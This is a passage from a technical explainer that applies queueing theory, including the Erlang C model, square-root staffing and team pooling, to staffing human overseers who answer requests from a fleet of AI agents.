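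*Finite-Time Behavior of the Erlang-C Model* (Nguyen, Varma and Maguluri, 2025) extends this picture to other margins. If the margin grows faster than √s, the gap approaches 1. If it grows more slowly, the gap approaches that of the single fast server. The paper also proves guarantees for teams of a specific size, but they are very loose. For a margin of exactly √s people, the guaranteed gap is 1/4,789, which would allow a relaxation time of 20 days in the example. Gamarnik and Goldberg's explicit error bounds are no tighter in practice, since they contain a factor of more than ten trillion. Both sets of bounds prove that recovery does not slow down without limit as the team grows, but a planner should take the actual times from the formula for the gap.

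All these results assume that every requester stays in the queue. Queues shorten when requesters give up, but van Leeuwaarden and Knessl (2013), in *Spectral gap of the Erlang A model in the Halfin-Whitt regime*, found that an overloaded system approaches its long-run behaviour extremely slowly if requesters rarely give up.

### How often a long queue forms

With 50 requests waiting, a new one waits about three minutes. The table gives the average time the queue takes to reach 50, starting with all overseers busy and no requests waiting, and the average time it then takes to clear.

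| Overseers | Relaxation time | Time to build a queue of 50 | Time to clear it | Share of time with 50 or more waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 40 h | 2.4 h | 5 h | 54% |
| 105 | 1 h 38 min | 7.5 h | 1 h | 4.5% |
| 110 | 25 min | 54 h | 30 min | 0.2% |

Together, the two times make up a full cycle, from an empty queue to 50 waiting and back, which takes about 7.4 hours with 101 overseers and 8.5 hours with 105. The smaller team goes through the cycle only slightly more often, but it takes five hours to recover instead of one. With β this small, an eight-hour shift has time for only about one such episode, which can take up most of the shift.

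Fralix, Knessl and van Leeuwaarden (2013), in *First passage times to congested states of many-server systems*, studied these times for the Halfin–Whitt diffusion. For a high level of b√s waiting requests, their formula for the average time to reach it is approximately

e^(βb) / (β²g(β))

answering times. The exponential has a large effect. A team of 110 that reaches 50 waiting requests after 54 hours on average needs about 6,400 hours, or almost nine months of round-the-clock work, to reach 100.

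The diffusion approximation is less accurate for rare events than for ordinary delays because the same exponential magnifies small errors in β. For 110 overseers and a queue of 50, the full diffusion formula gives 42 hours if the planner divides the margin by √s to get β, while the exact model gives 54 hours. For a team of this size, it is safer to calculate the time directly from the arrival and departure rates, as in the table.

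Fralix and colleagues also prove that the time to reach a very high level is nearly exponentially distributed, so a team that has gone a month without a severe queue is no more likely to get one in the next shift than it was at the start. For the 110 overseers, the exponential approximation puts the chance of reaching 50 waiting requests in an eight-hour shift at about 14%. This can happen without anyone making a mistake or the load rising.

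### Judging a team by one day

Because delays come in bunches, the share of requests that have to wait varies widely from shift to shift. Its standard deviation in the model is nearly eight percentage points, provided that shifts start with a typical number of requests in progress. It would not be unusual for the same team with the same load to have 16% of requests wait in one shift and 31% in another. If each of the roughly 8,000 requests in an eight-hour shift had an independent 24% chance of waiting, the standard deviation would be only half a point.

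Average waits vary even more relative to their size. With 110 overseers, the average wait over a shift has a mean of 8.5 seconds and a standard deviation of about 6 seconds. With 105, the mean is 37 seconds and the standard deviation is about 29 seconds. With 101, the relaxation time is five times the length of the shift, so a whole shift gives little more information than a single observation of the queue, and the standard deviation is about as large as the mean of 5 minutes 18 seconds.

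*Service-Level Variability of Inbound Call Centers* reaches a similar conclusion for the same queueing model. Call centres usually report service levels over periods of at most 24 hours, and the paper finds that service levels vary so much over such periods that planners should not base staffing on the expected level alone. It uses extensive simulations to approximate the full distribution of service levels, so that planners can control the variation as well.

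One bad shift is therefore weak evidence that a team is too small. If two of the 110 overseers left, the long-run share of requests that wait would rise from 24% to 33%, a change only slightly larger than the ordinary variation between shifts. With all 110 working, a manager would need nearly 60 shifts to measure that share to within a standard error of one percentage point. The load will probably change over that many shifts, so it is usually quicker to calculate the delay probability from the measured arrival rate and answering time, which stabilize much faster than the waits.

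## What one shared team saves over several separate ones

So far, all 1,000 AI agents have shared one team of overseers. A company might instead split the agents into ten groups of 100, perhaps because they work on different projects, and give each group its own team. Each team then has a load of 10, and the total load is still 100.

A team with load R needs a margin of β√R, so k such teams need kβ√R between them. A single team that serves all k groups has a load of kR and needs a margin of

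β√(kR) = √k × β√R.

Pooling therefore divides the margin by √k. It doesn't change the load term, kR, because the total work is the same however the company arranges its teams. With β = 1, the ten separate teams need a margin of 3.16 people each, or 31.6 in total, while the shared team needs 10. The shared team needs a smaller margin because surges in some groups are offset by lulls in others.

Nobody can hire 3.16 people, so the comparison needs whole numbers and the exact Erlang C formula. Answers again take six minutes on average.

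| Arrangement | Total staff | Requests that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten teams of 11 | 110 | 68% | 4 min 6 s |
| Ten teams of 13 | 130 | 28.5% | 34 s |
| Ten teams of 14 | 140 | 17% | 16 s |
| One team of 106 | 106 | 45% | 27 s |
| One team of 109 | 109 | 28.0% | 11 s |
| One team of 110 | 110 | 24% | 8.5 s |

Ten teams of 13 delay almost the same share of requests as one team of 109, so pooling saves 21 people out of 130, or 16%. Requests that do wait spend an average of two minutes in the queue of a small team, which has three people to spare, but 40 seconds in the queue of the shared team, which has nine. A company that cares only about the average wait across all requests could match the small teams with 106 people.

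It could also merge the teams and keep all 130 people. Then only about one request in 400 would have to wait.

### Idle in one team, waiting in the next

With ten separate teams of 13, an average of 30 of the 130 people are idle. Yet about 92% of the time, at least one request is waiting in one team while someone in another is idle. This can't happen with a shared queue, because any idle overseer takes the next request, whoever sent it.

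Separate queues are most wasteful when each person works alone. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (Mathijsen, 2017) compares servers who each have their own queue with the same number of servers sharing one. If ten overseers work alone and each is busy 90% of the time, the mean wait is 54 minutes. If the same ten share one queue and do the same work, the mean wait is four minutes.

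Engineers knew from experience that a shared team shortens waits long before anyone proved it in general. *Resource Sharing For Efficiency in Traffic Systems* (Smith and Whitt, 1981) supplied the proofs, remarking that specialists often assumed they were trivial or already published. For queues, when the two arrangements hold the same number of requests, the shared team has at least as many people working, so it finishes answers at least as fast. Over time it therefore holds fewer requests on average, and by Little's law the mean wait is shorter. A second proof extends the result to other arrival patterns and other distributions of answering times, provided answering times have the same distribution in every team.

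The saving from a merger is an average over all requests, so one group can still get worse service. Suppose two teams each have a load of 10, but one has 15 people and the other has 11. In the first, 10% of requests wait, and in the second 68% do. After a merger, 14% of all requests wait, and the mean wait falls from about two minutes to nine seconds. But the group that used to have 15 overseers gets slightly worse service, so its manager has a reason to oppose the merger even though it is good for the company.

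### How the gain changes with size

The next table shows what happens when two equal teams merge and keep β = 1.

| Load of each team | Total staff before | Staff after | People saved | Share of staff saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.3 | 24.5 | 1.9 | 7% |
| 100 | 220 | 214.1 | 5.9 | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 2,063 | 2,045 | 18.5 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 20,200 | 20,141 | 58.6 | 0.3% |

The number of people saved by combining teams grows with the square root of the load, but the saving as a share of total staff shrinks by the same factor. This is because most of the chance variation in the work of a team of a hundred already averages out.

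For a fixed total load, most of the saving also comes from the first mergers. Ten teams with a total load of 100 need a margin of 31.6 people, two teams need 14.1 and one needs 10. So a company with a good reason to keep two sites still gets about 80% of what full pooling would save.

### Short questions behind long ones

Smith and Whitt call it crucial that all teams have the same distribution of answering times. If the distributions differ, a few long jobs can hold up many short ones.

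Suppose two overseers have separate queues and are each busy half the time. One answers 30 questions an hour, which take a minute each on average. The other carries out investigations that take eight hours on average. The questions wait about a minute. If the two overseers instead share one queue and take work in order of arrival, then when one starts an investigation, there is a one-in-three chance that another investigation will arrive before it ends. The second overseer soon takes the new investigation, and nobody answers questions for the next four hours on average, so about 120 questions pile up. If investigations were twice as long and half as frequent, about 240 questions would pile up, whereas with separate queues the questions would still wait only about a minute.

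A team of two is an extreme case, because two long jobs can occupy all of it. A team of a hundred is much harder to block, but differences in job length still matter there because they make answering times more variable. In *Understanding the Efficiency of Multi-Server Service Systems* (1992), Whitt showed that larger teams can run at higher utilization for the same quality of service, and that more variable arrivals or answering times lower the utilization they can sustain. When unlike teams merge, the added variability therefore counteracts the gain from size.

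Whether requests are too different to share a team depends on the case. A Bell Labs paper, *Sharing Servers in Non-Markovian Queueing Systems with Delay Objectives* (1988), calculates how many servers are needed to meet a separate delay target for each stream of requests, and finds sharing efficient as long as the answering times do not differ too much. *Partitioning Customers into Service Groups* (Whitt, 1999) gives methods for deciding when to split requests into groups and how many servers to give each group. These methods assume that the system can classify a request when it arrives. For AI agents, this may be easy when the request is to approve a single command, but hard when a brief question turns out to need an hour of reading.

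### Overseers who know only some subjects

The calculations also assume that every overseer can answer every request. If the ten groups of agents work in ten different fields, every overseer would need training in all ten, which is expensive and may be impossible. But teaching each person a second field seems to help much more than adding a third or a tenth.

In *A Staffing Algorithm for Call Centers with Skill-Based Routing*, Wallace and Whitt simulated call centres in which the time to handle a call did not depend on its type or on who took it. When each person had just two skills, in suitable combinations, the centres performed almost as well as when everyone had every skill, and needed nearly the same number of staff.

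Mazzuchi and Wallace (2004), in *Analyzing Skill-Based Routing Call Centers Using Discrete-Event Simulation and Design Experiment*, tested this more widely. Their centre had 60 people in four groups of 15, four types of call, and calls that lasted ten minutes on average. They set the volume of each type at one of three levels and gave each person between one and four skills, for 324 combinations in all. Two skills again did almost as well as four. There was a good deal to gain, too. At their lightest total load, 48, the Erlang C formula has 32% of calls waiting in four separate groups and 6% in a single team of 60. (This ignores their limit of 70 telephone lines.)

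The phrase "suitable combinations" matters because the choice of who learns which subject determines which teams can help each other. Suppose overseers for subjects A and B learn each other's subject, those for C and D do the same, and so on through the ten subjects. This creates five closed pairs, with a total margin of 22.4 people instead of 31.6. If the A team instead learns B, the B team learns C, and so on until the last team learns A, each person still learns only one extra subject, but a surplus in any team can relieve a shortage in any other. When C is swamped, for example, people from B can step in while people from A cover for them.

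Theoretical work on very large systems supports the same conclusion. Tsitsiklis and Xu, in *Flexible Queueing Architectures* (2015), found that very limited flexibility can preserve the capacity and delay advantages of full flexibility if who can serve whom is chosen carefully. *Heavy-Traffic Universality of Redundancy Systems with Assignment Constraints* (2020) finds that a system with restricted assignments behaves like a fully flexible one near full load, as long as it has no local bottleneck. In a help queue, a bottleneck would be a set of subjects that bring more work than the people who know them can do. Once there are no bottlenecks, extra flexibility adds little, though it can protect against a wrong forecast of how the load divides among subjects.

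Another option is to leave most people in their own teams and add a small central reserve. *Queuing with future information* (2012) describes a model in which every station has its own server and a central server always helps the most loaded station. Even a small central share reduces delays exponentially as the load approaches capacity. This result is less useful for staffing than it sounds because the model combines all the central capacity in one very fast server, and ten floating overseers cannot answer one question ten times as fast.

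*Mathematical Models and Solution Approach for Staff Scheduling with Cross-Training*, a thesis that uses data from a call-centre company, estimates that training 30% to 40% of the staff in two of the nine skills would cut staffing cost by 4% to 9% and improve service. That is well below the 16% saving in the ten-team example, but the thesis plans whole schedules, where shift patterns also limit what a company can save.

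### Urgent requests

Managers often want a separate team for urgent requests. Priorities in a shared team usually do the job better.

Suppose a tenth of the 1,000 agents' requests are urgent. A separate team for them would have a load of 10. With 13 people, it would delay 28.5% of urgent requests, and the mean wait would be 34 seconds. If the shared team of 110 handles all requests, and any overseer who becomes free takes waiting urgent requests first, without interrupting answers already under way, the mean wait for urgent requests is 0.9 seconds. For the rest, it rises from 8.5 seconds to 9.4. When urgent and other requests have the same distribution of answering times, the order of service does not change the mean wait over all requests. The total waiting time saved on urgent requests is therefore added to the others, but it is spread over nine times as many requests.

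With priority alone, an urgent request still finds everyone busy 24% of the time. To lower this share, the team has to keep someone free. Gurvich, Armony and Mandelbaum (2008), in *Service-Level Differentiation in Call Centers with Fully Flexible Servers*, give each class of request a threshold. A request may start only if no request of a higher class is waiting and the number of idle overseers exceeds the threshold for its class. Suppose routine requests have a threshold of one, which reserves the last idle overseer for urgent work. Then the share of urgent requests that wait falls from 24% to about 2.5%, while the share of routine requests that wait rises to about 28%. Reserving one overseer reduces urgent waits this much because urgent requests are few and another overseer finishes an answer every few seconds.

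The main result is that a planner can choose the staffing level and the priorities separately. The team needs as many people as a single class of requests would need for the same total load and overall average wait. The thresholds then divide the waiting among the classes. The company therefore needs to forecast only the total load when it hires, and can set priorities later, when it knows how many requests of each class arrive.

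Gurvich and colleagues tested the method on three equally common classes with three-minute calls. The targets were an average wait of less than a minute over all calls, an answer within 10 seconds for 80% of first-class calls, and an answer within 20 seconds for 80% of second-class calls. For loads from 15 to 100, the method's staffing level was at most one person below what was needed. At a load of 100, it gave 103 people and needed no thresholds. With ordinary priorities, the standard formula for such queues gives mean waits of 2 seconds for the first class, 5 seconds for the second and nearly 2 minutes for the third.

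They also show that a target can allow very long waits if it leaves out the average. In one example, two classes each bring 200 half-hour calls an hour, for a total load of 200, and at most 60% of each class may wait longer than a minute. A single queue needs 205 people to meet this target. Only 201 are needed if the classes alternate absolute priority from one busy spell to the next, but the average wait is then about half an hour, and more than 20% of callers wait over 45 minutes. This still meets the target because the target doesn't limit how long callers wait once they have passed the one-minute mark.

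All of this assumes that requests of every class take equally long to answer. Gurvich and colleagues warn that if urgent requests take much longer or shorter than routine ones, the problem becomes much harder and the simple separation no longer holds.

### Separate inboxes

Some companies may prefer to assign each request to an overseer as soon as it arrives, so that the overseer can see what is coming and prepare. The natural rule is to send it to the overseer with the fewest requests. *Join the Shortest Queue with Many Servers. The Heavy Traffic Asymptotics* (Eschenfeldt and Gamarnik, 2015) studied this rule in the Halfin–Whitt limit.

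With a shared queue, a fixed share of requests wait, and the time each one waits shrinks as 1/√s. With separate inboxes, the share that wait shrinks as 1/√s, but each of those requests must wait for its assigned overseer to finish the current answer, which takes another six minutes on average in the example. The request stays in that inbox even if another overseer becomes free first.

The average wait shrinks as 1/√s with either a shared queue or separate inboxes, so good routing recovers most of the benefit of pooling. Its average wait can't be shorter than the shared queue's, which is 8.5 seconds with 110 overseers. A request that has to wait in an inbox waits about six minutes, so at least 2.4% of requests must wait. Inboxes rarely hold more than one waiting request, because the routing rule adds a second only when every overseer already has one.

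Which system looks better therefore depends on the measure. Cao, He and colleagues (2020), in *To Pool or Not to Pool*, simulated a call centre of 100 people with a load of 120, which it could handle only because some callers hung up. With one queue, 37% of callers could get an answer within 20 seconds. With separate queues and the shortest-queue rule, 55% could, but the average wait for a patient caller rose from 44 seconds to 61. For agents whose work stops while they wait, the average is usually the better guide.

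### The cost of lost context

An overseer who already knows a project can often answer at once, while one who doesn't has to read up on it first. So pooling may make questions take longer to answer, and none of the calculations above allow for this.

In the ten-team example, pooling saves 21 people if the mean answering time stays at 6 minutes. Each 1% added to that time adds one person to the load and slightly raises the margin needed above it. If answers take 10% longer, the shared team needs 120 people, and pooling saves 10. The saving disappears if answers take about 20% longer, or about 7 minutes 13 seconds, because the load is then about 120 and a single team needs all 130 of the original people to keep the share of delayed requests at 28.5%.

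This break-even point counts only the staff and the share of requests that wait, but an agent is also idle while the overseer reads. If the company merges the teams and keeps all 130 people, it removes nearly all of the 34-second average wait. Agents then get their answers sooner only if the average answer takes less than about 34 seconds, or 9%, longer than before.

Larger teams gain proportionally less from pooling, so a smaller slowdown from lost context is enough to cancel the benefit. With β = 1, merging ten teams that each have a load of 100 no longer reduces the number of people needed once answers take 6.7% longer. For ten teams with a load of 1,000 each, the limit is 2.2%. At that size, even a brief handover can require more extra staff than pooling saves.

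Cao and colleagues cite a study of a supermarket where cashiers worked 10.7% faster with their own queues, and one of an emergency department where assigning patients to particular physicians shortened stays by 17%. A 10.7% difference in speed would cancel about half the saving from merging ten teams with a load of 10 each, and more than all of it if each team had a load of 100. Neither study isolates the effect of lost context. The supermarket researchers attributed the difference mainly to social loafing, the tendency to work less hard when others share the task. The emergency department researchers credited physicians' clearer responsibility for their own patients, and length of stay includes much more than the physician's working time. Overseers may also change their pace when the queue is long, which is covered in a later section.

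A company can pool its teams partially, with each team keeping its own requests and passing one on only when all its people are busy. A team of 13 with a load of 10 would pass on about 8% of its requests according to the Erlang loss formula, ignoring the help it gives other teams. If the ten teams shared one queue, about 90% of requests would go to an overseer from another team. If such an overseer needs 20% longer to answer, the average answer takes 18% longer with a shared queue but only about 2% longer with overflow. The designated supervisors in Alibaba's customer service, described later, also keep context in one place. An overflow rule could preserve much of that advantage without making requests wait for one busy person.

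## Choosing the multiple, and how exact the rule is for small teams

Most of the examples so far have used β = 1. A planner who wants a different balance between waiting and idle time can work out β from a service target, such as "at most 10% of requests may wait", or by comparing the cost of an hour of waiting with the cost of an hour of an overseer's time.

### A limit on how many requests wait

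If at most a share ε of requests may wait, the planner solves g(β) = ε and rounds R + β√R up to a whole number. The formula for g turns the equation into

βΦ(β)/φ(β) = 1/ε − 1.

β has to be found numerically, but trial and error is quick because the left side of the equation rises steadily with β. For a target of 10%, the right side is 9. The left side is 8.6 at β = 1.4 and 9.0 at β = 1.42. The answer does not depend on the load, so the planner can solve the equation once and reuse β for a team of any size.

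The table shows the team size this gives for the load of 100 from the 1,000 AI agents, next to the smallest team that meets the target under the exact Erlang C formula.

| Target | β | R + β√R | Rounded up | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51 | 105.1 | 106 | 106 |
| 20% | 1.06 | 110.6 | 111 | 111 |
| 10% | 1.42 | 114.2 | 115 | 115 |
| 5% | 1.74 | 117.4 | 118 | 119 |
| 1% | 2.37 | 123.7 | 124 | 125 |
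| 0.1% | 3.12 | 131.2 | 132 | 134 |

Strict targets require fewer extra people than you might expect. Cutting the share of requests that wait from one in ten to one in a thousand takes 19 more people, or 17% of the staff.

Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues compared the two staffing levels for several loads and found that the levels never differed by more than one server. The last row of the table shows that this doesn't hold for very strict targets.

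### A limit in seconds

Call centres often promise to answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds. To check such a target, the planner can take the earlier formula for the share of requests that wait longer than T and put g(β) in place of the exact delay probability:

g(β) × e^(−(s − R)T),

with T in mean answering times. Twenty seconds is 1/18 of a six-minute answer. With 108 overseers, β is 0.8 and the formula gives 0.315 × e^(−8/18), or 20.2%, which just misses the target. With 109 it gives 16.1%. The exact figures are 21.1% and 17.0%, so the team needs 109 people. The approximate formula reaches exactly 20% at 108.04 people, and a planner who rounded that to the nearest whole number would hire one person too few.

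The difficulty of meeting a fixed wait target in seconds depends on the size of the team. The next table gives the smallest team that meets the 20-second target at each load.

| Load | Staff | β | Requests that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 1.26 | 17% | 16 s |
| 100 | 109 | 0.90 | 28% | 11 s |
| 1,000 | 1,017 | 0.54 | 48% | 10 s |
| 10,000 | 10,024 | 0.24 | 73% | 11 s |

The margin grows much more slowly than √R and never has to exceed 29 people. Even if every request had to wait, a margin of 29 would keep the share that waits over 20 seconds to e^(−29/18), just under 20%. A company that keeps the same target as it grows therefore moves into the efficiency-driven regime, probably without meaning to.

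The team of 10,024 is risky even though it meets its target in the long run. Its relaxation time is about seven hours, so one bad spell can last a whole shift, and a load a quarter of a percent above the forecast would use up the margin. To keep β constant as it grows, the company has to shorten the time limit in proportion to 1/√R or limit the share of requests that wait at all.

### Putting a price on waiting

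Borst, Mandelbaum and Reiman's *Dimensioning Large Call Centers* chooses β by minimizing the combined cost of staff and waiting. Let k be the hourly cost of an overseer divided by the hourly cost of one waiting agent. If we count money in units of one agent's hour of waiting, the team's hourly cost is ks plus the average number of agents waiting:

kR + k(s − R) + C(s, R) × R/(s − R).

The company pays kR whatever it does, because the work itself takes R people. With s = R + β√R, and g(β) in place of the exact delay probability, the rest becomes

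√R × (kβ + g(β)/β).

The load appears only as a factor in front, so the best β depends on k alone. A larger β raises the staffing term and lowers the waiting term, and their sum has a single minimum. Setting its derivative to zero gives

k = g(β) + g(β)(2 − g(β))/β².

A planner can find β from this by trial and error, or enter an existing team's β to see what price of waiting would justify it.

| k | Best β | R + β√R at load 100 | Exact optimum | Requests that wait | Mean wait |
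|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 103.1 | 103 | 68% | 82 s |
| 1 | 0.84 | 108.4 | 108 | 33% | 15 s |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 116.7 | 117 | 6.4% | 1.4 s |
| 0.01 | 2.47 | 124.7 | 126 | 0.8% | 0.1 s |

(The last two columns are for the exact optimum. At k = 1, a team of 109 costs practically the same as one of 108.)

If an hour of waiting costs as much as an hour of an overseer's time, the rule gives a team of about 108. If waiting costs a hundred times as much, the rule gives about 125, which is only about 16% more. The increase is small because a few extra people remove nearly all the waiting, so adding more would save little even when waiting is expensive.

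This makes the cost approach practical even though it's hard to say what an hour of an agent's time is worth. Stopping halfway through a task may cost almost nothing if the agent is tidying a spreadsheet, or a great deal if it is restoring a failed service. But the planner only has to estimate this value to within a factor of two or three, since an error that large changes a team of this size by a few people.

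Technion gives a closed approximation for the best β from the same work. With r = 1/k, the price of waiting relative to staff, it is

β ≈ √(r / (1 + r(√(π/2) − 1))) for r below 10,

β ≈ √(2 ln(r/√(2π))) for r of 10 or more.

When waiting costs little, the formula is close to √r. The margin is then so small that nearly every request waits, so g(β) is close to 1, and kβ + 1/β is smallest at β = 1/√k. When waiting costs a lot, the formula gives the β at which the height of the bell curve, φ(β), equals k.

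Technion calls this a very good approximation. It gives 0.89 at r = 1 and 1.66 at r = 10, where the true optima are 0.84 and 1.67. At r = 100 it gives 2.72 instead of 2.47, because g(β) is closer to φ(β)/β than to φ(β). That difference amounts to two or three people for a load of 100, but 24 for a load of 10,000. For a large team with high waiting costs, it is better to solve the equation numerically.

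*Dimensioning Large Call Centers* also tests the rule against the exact optimum, for systems from very small to extremely large. The rule matched the optimum or came within one server of it. In the table, the rule finds the optimum in three rows and misses it by one in the fourth.

### The price that a target implies

Technion uses the cost model to interpret the 20-second target for a call centre with 6,000 four-minute calls an hour, a load of 400. The centre needs 411 people to meet the target, so β is 0.55. That would be optimal if an hour of a caller's time were worth about a third as much as an hour of a server's. If the company valued callers' time five times as highly as its staff's, β would be 1.4 and the centre would need 428 people. Servers would be idle 7% of the time instead of 3%, and about one caller in a hundred would wait more than 20 seconds, instead of one in five.

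The same calculation for the four loads in the 20-second table shows how inconsistent a uniform target is. At a load of 10, the target makes sense if an hour of an agent's waiting is worth about 3.4 hours of an overseer's time. At a load of 100 the figure is 1.2 hours, at 1,000 it is 0.33, and at 10,000 it is 0.06. A company that gives all its teams this target is valuing an hour of an agent's waiting more than fifty times as highly in the smallest team as in the largest.

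Technion concludes that a target is easier to formulate, but a cost is easier to grasp. Either works for a single team of stable size. If the team will grow tenfold, the cost model is the better guide because the price of an agent's time doesn't obviously change with the number of agents.

### How far the limit is from the truth

All these calculations use the limit g(β), which D'Auria proved is always below the exact delay probability. The next table shows the gap when β = 1, where the limit is 0.223.

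| Servers | Load | Lower bound | Exact delay probability | Upper bound | Corrected approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.366 | 0.382 | 0.394 | 0.451 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.327 | 0.333 | 0.339 | 0.364 |
| 5 | 3.21 | 0.289 | 0.291 | 0.293 | 0.302 |
| 10 | 7.30 | 0.269 | 0.270 | 0.271 | 0.275 |
| 20 | 16.0 | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0.257 | 0.259 |
| 100 | 90.5 | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| 1,000 | 968.9 | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0.228 |

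The limit underestimates the number of delays by a third for two servers, 17% for ten, and 6% for a hundred.

The bounds come from Janssen, van Leeuwaarden and Zwart, in *Refining square root staffing by expanding Erlang C*, and they hold for every team size and every load below it. They use two close relatives of β:

α = √(−2s(1 − ρ + ln ρ)) and γ = (s − R)/√s.

The delay probability is at most

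1 / [ρ + γ(Φ(α)/φ(α) + 2/(3√s))],

and adding 1/((12s − 1)φ(α)) inside the round brackets gives the lower bound. The structure is the same as that of g(β), which is what remains when s grows, since ρ then approaches 1 and both α and γ approach β.

Using α removes the error from one of the approximations in the derivation of g. Stirling's formula left the exponent s − R + s ln ρ, which the derivation replaced with −½β², but the exponent is exactly −½α². For 110 servers and a load of 100, α is 0.984 and γ is 0.953. The bounds on the delay probability are 23.69% and 23.71%, and the exact value is 23.70%.

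A planner searching for the best β also needs to know that the approximation holds across the whole search range. *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty* (2013) shows that Janssen and colleagues' bounds converge uniformly to the Erlang C formula under square-root staffing, so one sufficiently large load makes the error small for every β. Numerical evidence in the same paper suggests that g(β) also converges uniformly. At a load of 100, g(β) differs most from the exact value near β = 0.9, by about 1.4 percentage points.

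For strict targets, though, a small gap in percentage points can be a large relative error. With 133 servers and a load of 100, g(β) is 0.05% and the true delay probability is 0.10%, almost twice as high.

### Why the correction is a constant

Janssen and colleagues also worked out the next term in the approximation, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√R. For β = 1 it gives

C ≈ 0.223 + 0.141/√R,

the corrected approximation in the table. It is poor for a single server but accurate to half a percentage point from about ten servers upward.

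At β = 1, the plain rule is about a third of a person short, whether the load is 100 or 10,000. The error in the delay probability is 0.141/√R. One extra server raises β by 1/√R, which lowers the delay probability by about 0.40/√R. Both amounts shrink at the same rate as the team grows, so making up for the error always takes about 0.141/0.40, or 0.35, of a server.

For a general target ε, with β the solution of g(β) = ε, the correction is

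β × [(1 − ε)(β/2 + β³/6) + ε(β/3 + β³/6)] / (1 − ε + β²)

servers. It looks complicated, but it requires nothing except the β that the planner has already found. Janssen and colleagues compared the plain rule with the exact solution before rounding. The rule fell short by the following number of servers.

| Target | Load 1 | Load 10 | Load 100 | Load 1,000 | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
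| 10% | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.1% | 1.63 | 1.79 | 1.87 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| 0.001% | 2.74 | 3.08 | 3.25 | 3.33 | 3.36 |

The shortfall hardly changes as the load grows a thousandfold from left to right. This is why the rule works so well for small teams, with an error of less than one person for any target looser than about 2%. With the correction, the staffing level is off by at most 0.06 servers for the 10% target and 0.62 for the strictest one, and the errors are largest at a load of 1. Adding the correction before rounding up gives the exact answer in all six rows of this section's first table.

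For very strict targets the correction grows like ⅓ ln(1/ε), so making the target ten times stricter adds a little less than one person. As a safe shortcut, Janssen and colleagues suggest adding n servers to the plain rule when the target is 10⁻ⁿ.

The shortfall matters most when a small team has a strict target. Suppose a team with a load of 1 may delay only one request in 100,000. The plain rule gives 5.3 servers, which rounds up to 6, but the team needs 9. With 6, about 61 requests in 100,000 would wait. Such a target might make sense for an emergency line, so the plain rule is unsuitable for staffing one.

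### What an error of one or two people costs

When the planner minimizes cost instead of meeting a target, the error matters even less, because total cost changes little near its minimum. With a load of 100 and k = 1, the hourly cost, including waiting and measured in overseers' wages, is as follows.

| Overseers | Hourly cost |
|---|---|
| 103 | 125.7 |
| 106 | 113.4 |
| 108 | 112.1 |
| 110 | 112.4 |
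| 113 | 114.1 |

Having two people more than the best team size adds about a quarter of one person's wage to the hourly cost. Cost rises faster when the team is too small. Being five people short adds 13.6 wages, while having five too many adds only 2. A planner who is unsure of the load should therefore round up generously.

For larger teams, being δ people away from the optimum costs roughly 1.6δ²/√R wages when k = 1. At a load of R = 10,000, an error of two people costs about 0.06 of a wage.

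Borst and colleagues proved that the extra cost of the square-root rule becomes small compared with √R as the load R grows. Janssen and colleagues proved that with their correction, the extra cost shrinks to zero in proportion to 1/√R. Randhawa (2012) then showed in *Optimality Gap of Asymptotically-derived Prescriptions in Queueing Systems* that the plain rule's extra cost shrinks at the same rate, so a larger team loses less money by using it, even though its total costs are much higher. The extra cost still shrinks to zero if the team's size differs from the rule's answer by a number of people that grows more slowly than the fourth root of R, which fits the δ²/√R in the formula above.

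Flatness alone does not prove this, because the formula for the average queue has an error that does not shrink as the team grows and could, in principle, change which of two staffing levels looks better. Randhawa proved that this error is almost the same at neighbouring levels, so it cancels out when the planner compares them.

All of this assumes that a two-minute wait costs twice as much as a one-minute wait. If it costs four times as much, say because work that depends on the stalled agent also begins to stall, the square-root rule is no longer optimal. Long waits then account for most of the cost, and they become rarer as a team grows, so the margin can grow more slowly than √R. When cost rises with the square of the wait, the margin that minimizes cost for a very large team is proportional to the cube root of the load.

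### Rounding, and when to use the exact formula

When the rule gives a fractional number of people, a planner with a service target should round up. If the goal is to minimize cost, it's best to calculate the total cost for the whole numbers on either side and pick the cheaper.

Rounding hides much of the rule's error. Janssen and colleagues' results for the 10% target cover ten loads between 1 and 1,000. After rounding up, the plain rule gives the right number of servers for seven of them and one too few for the other three (10, 500 and 1,000). At those three loads, the share of requests that wait is still only 10.2% or 10.3%. The rule falls one short when a whole number happens to lie between its answer and the exact answer before rounding, a gap of about half a person. This has little to do with the size of the team.

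In very small teams, the bigger problem is that a planner can only add whole people. With a load of 1, two servers delay 33% of requests, three delay 9% and four delay 2%. No team size delays 20%, so a planner with that target has to hire three servers and provide much better service than the target requires. At a load of 100, going from 110 servers to 111 changes the share of requests delayed by less than four percentage points, so the planner can get close to almost any target.

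The exact formula takes one spreadsheet row per server, using the Erlang B steps from the first section. There is little reason not to use it for a particular team, especially if the target is below 2% or the team has fewer than about ten people. The square-root rule is more useful for seeing how staffing should change when the load doubles, or for choosing β before anyone knows the load.

An exact formula still needs an accurate load. If answers take 6 minutes 20 seconds instead of 6 minutes, the load rises from 100 to 105.6 and, with a team of 110, the share of requests that have to wait rises from 24% to more than half. An error of a third of a person is negligible by comparison. Measuring how long answers take is usually a better use of time than refining β.

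### Newer results for finite teams

Everything above concerns long-run averages, which a team with a changing load may never reach. Nguyen and colleagues also give bounds that hold at any given time, for a team of any size, on the average queue, the chance of a long queue and the chance that at least one server is idle. These bounds depend on how far the team's initial probabilities are from their long-run values.

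How useful this kind of bound is depends on the starting point. If all 110 overseers are busy and nobody is waiting, the relaxation time of 25 minutes from earlier gives a bound of about 1 hour 40 minutes. After that time, the chance that a new request has to wait is within five percentage points of its long-run 24%. If the team starts with no requests, the same calculation gives about 22 hours. The number of requests in progress actually gets close to 100 within half an hour, but the calculation gives a much longer time because an empty system is so improbable in the long run that this measure of distance starts out enormous. To plan the start of a shift, a manager would do better to simulate the queue or calculate its probabilities minute by minute.

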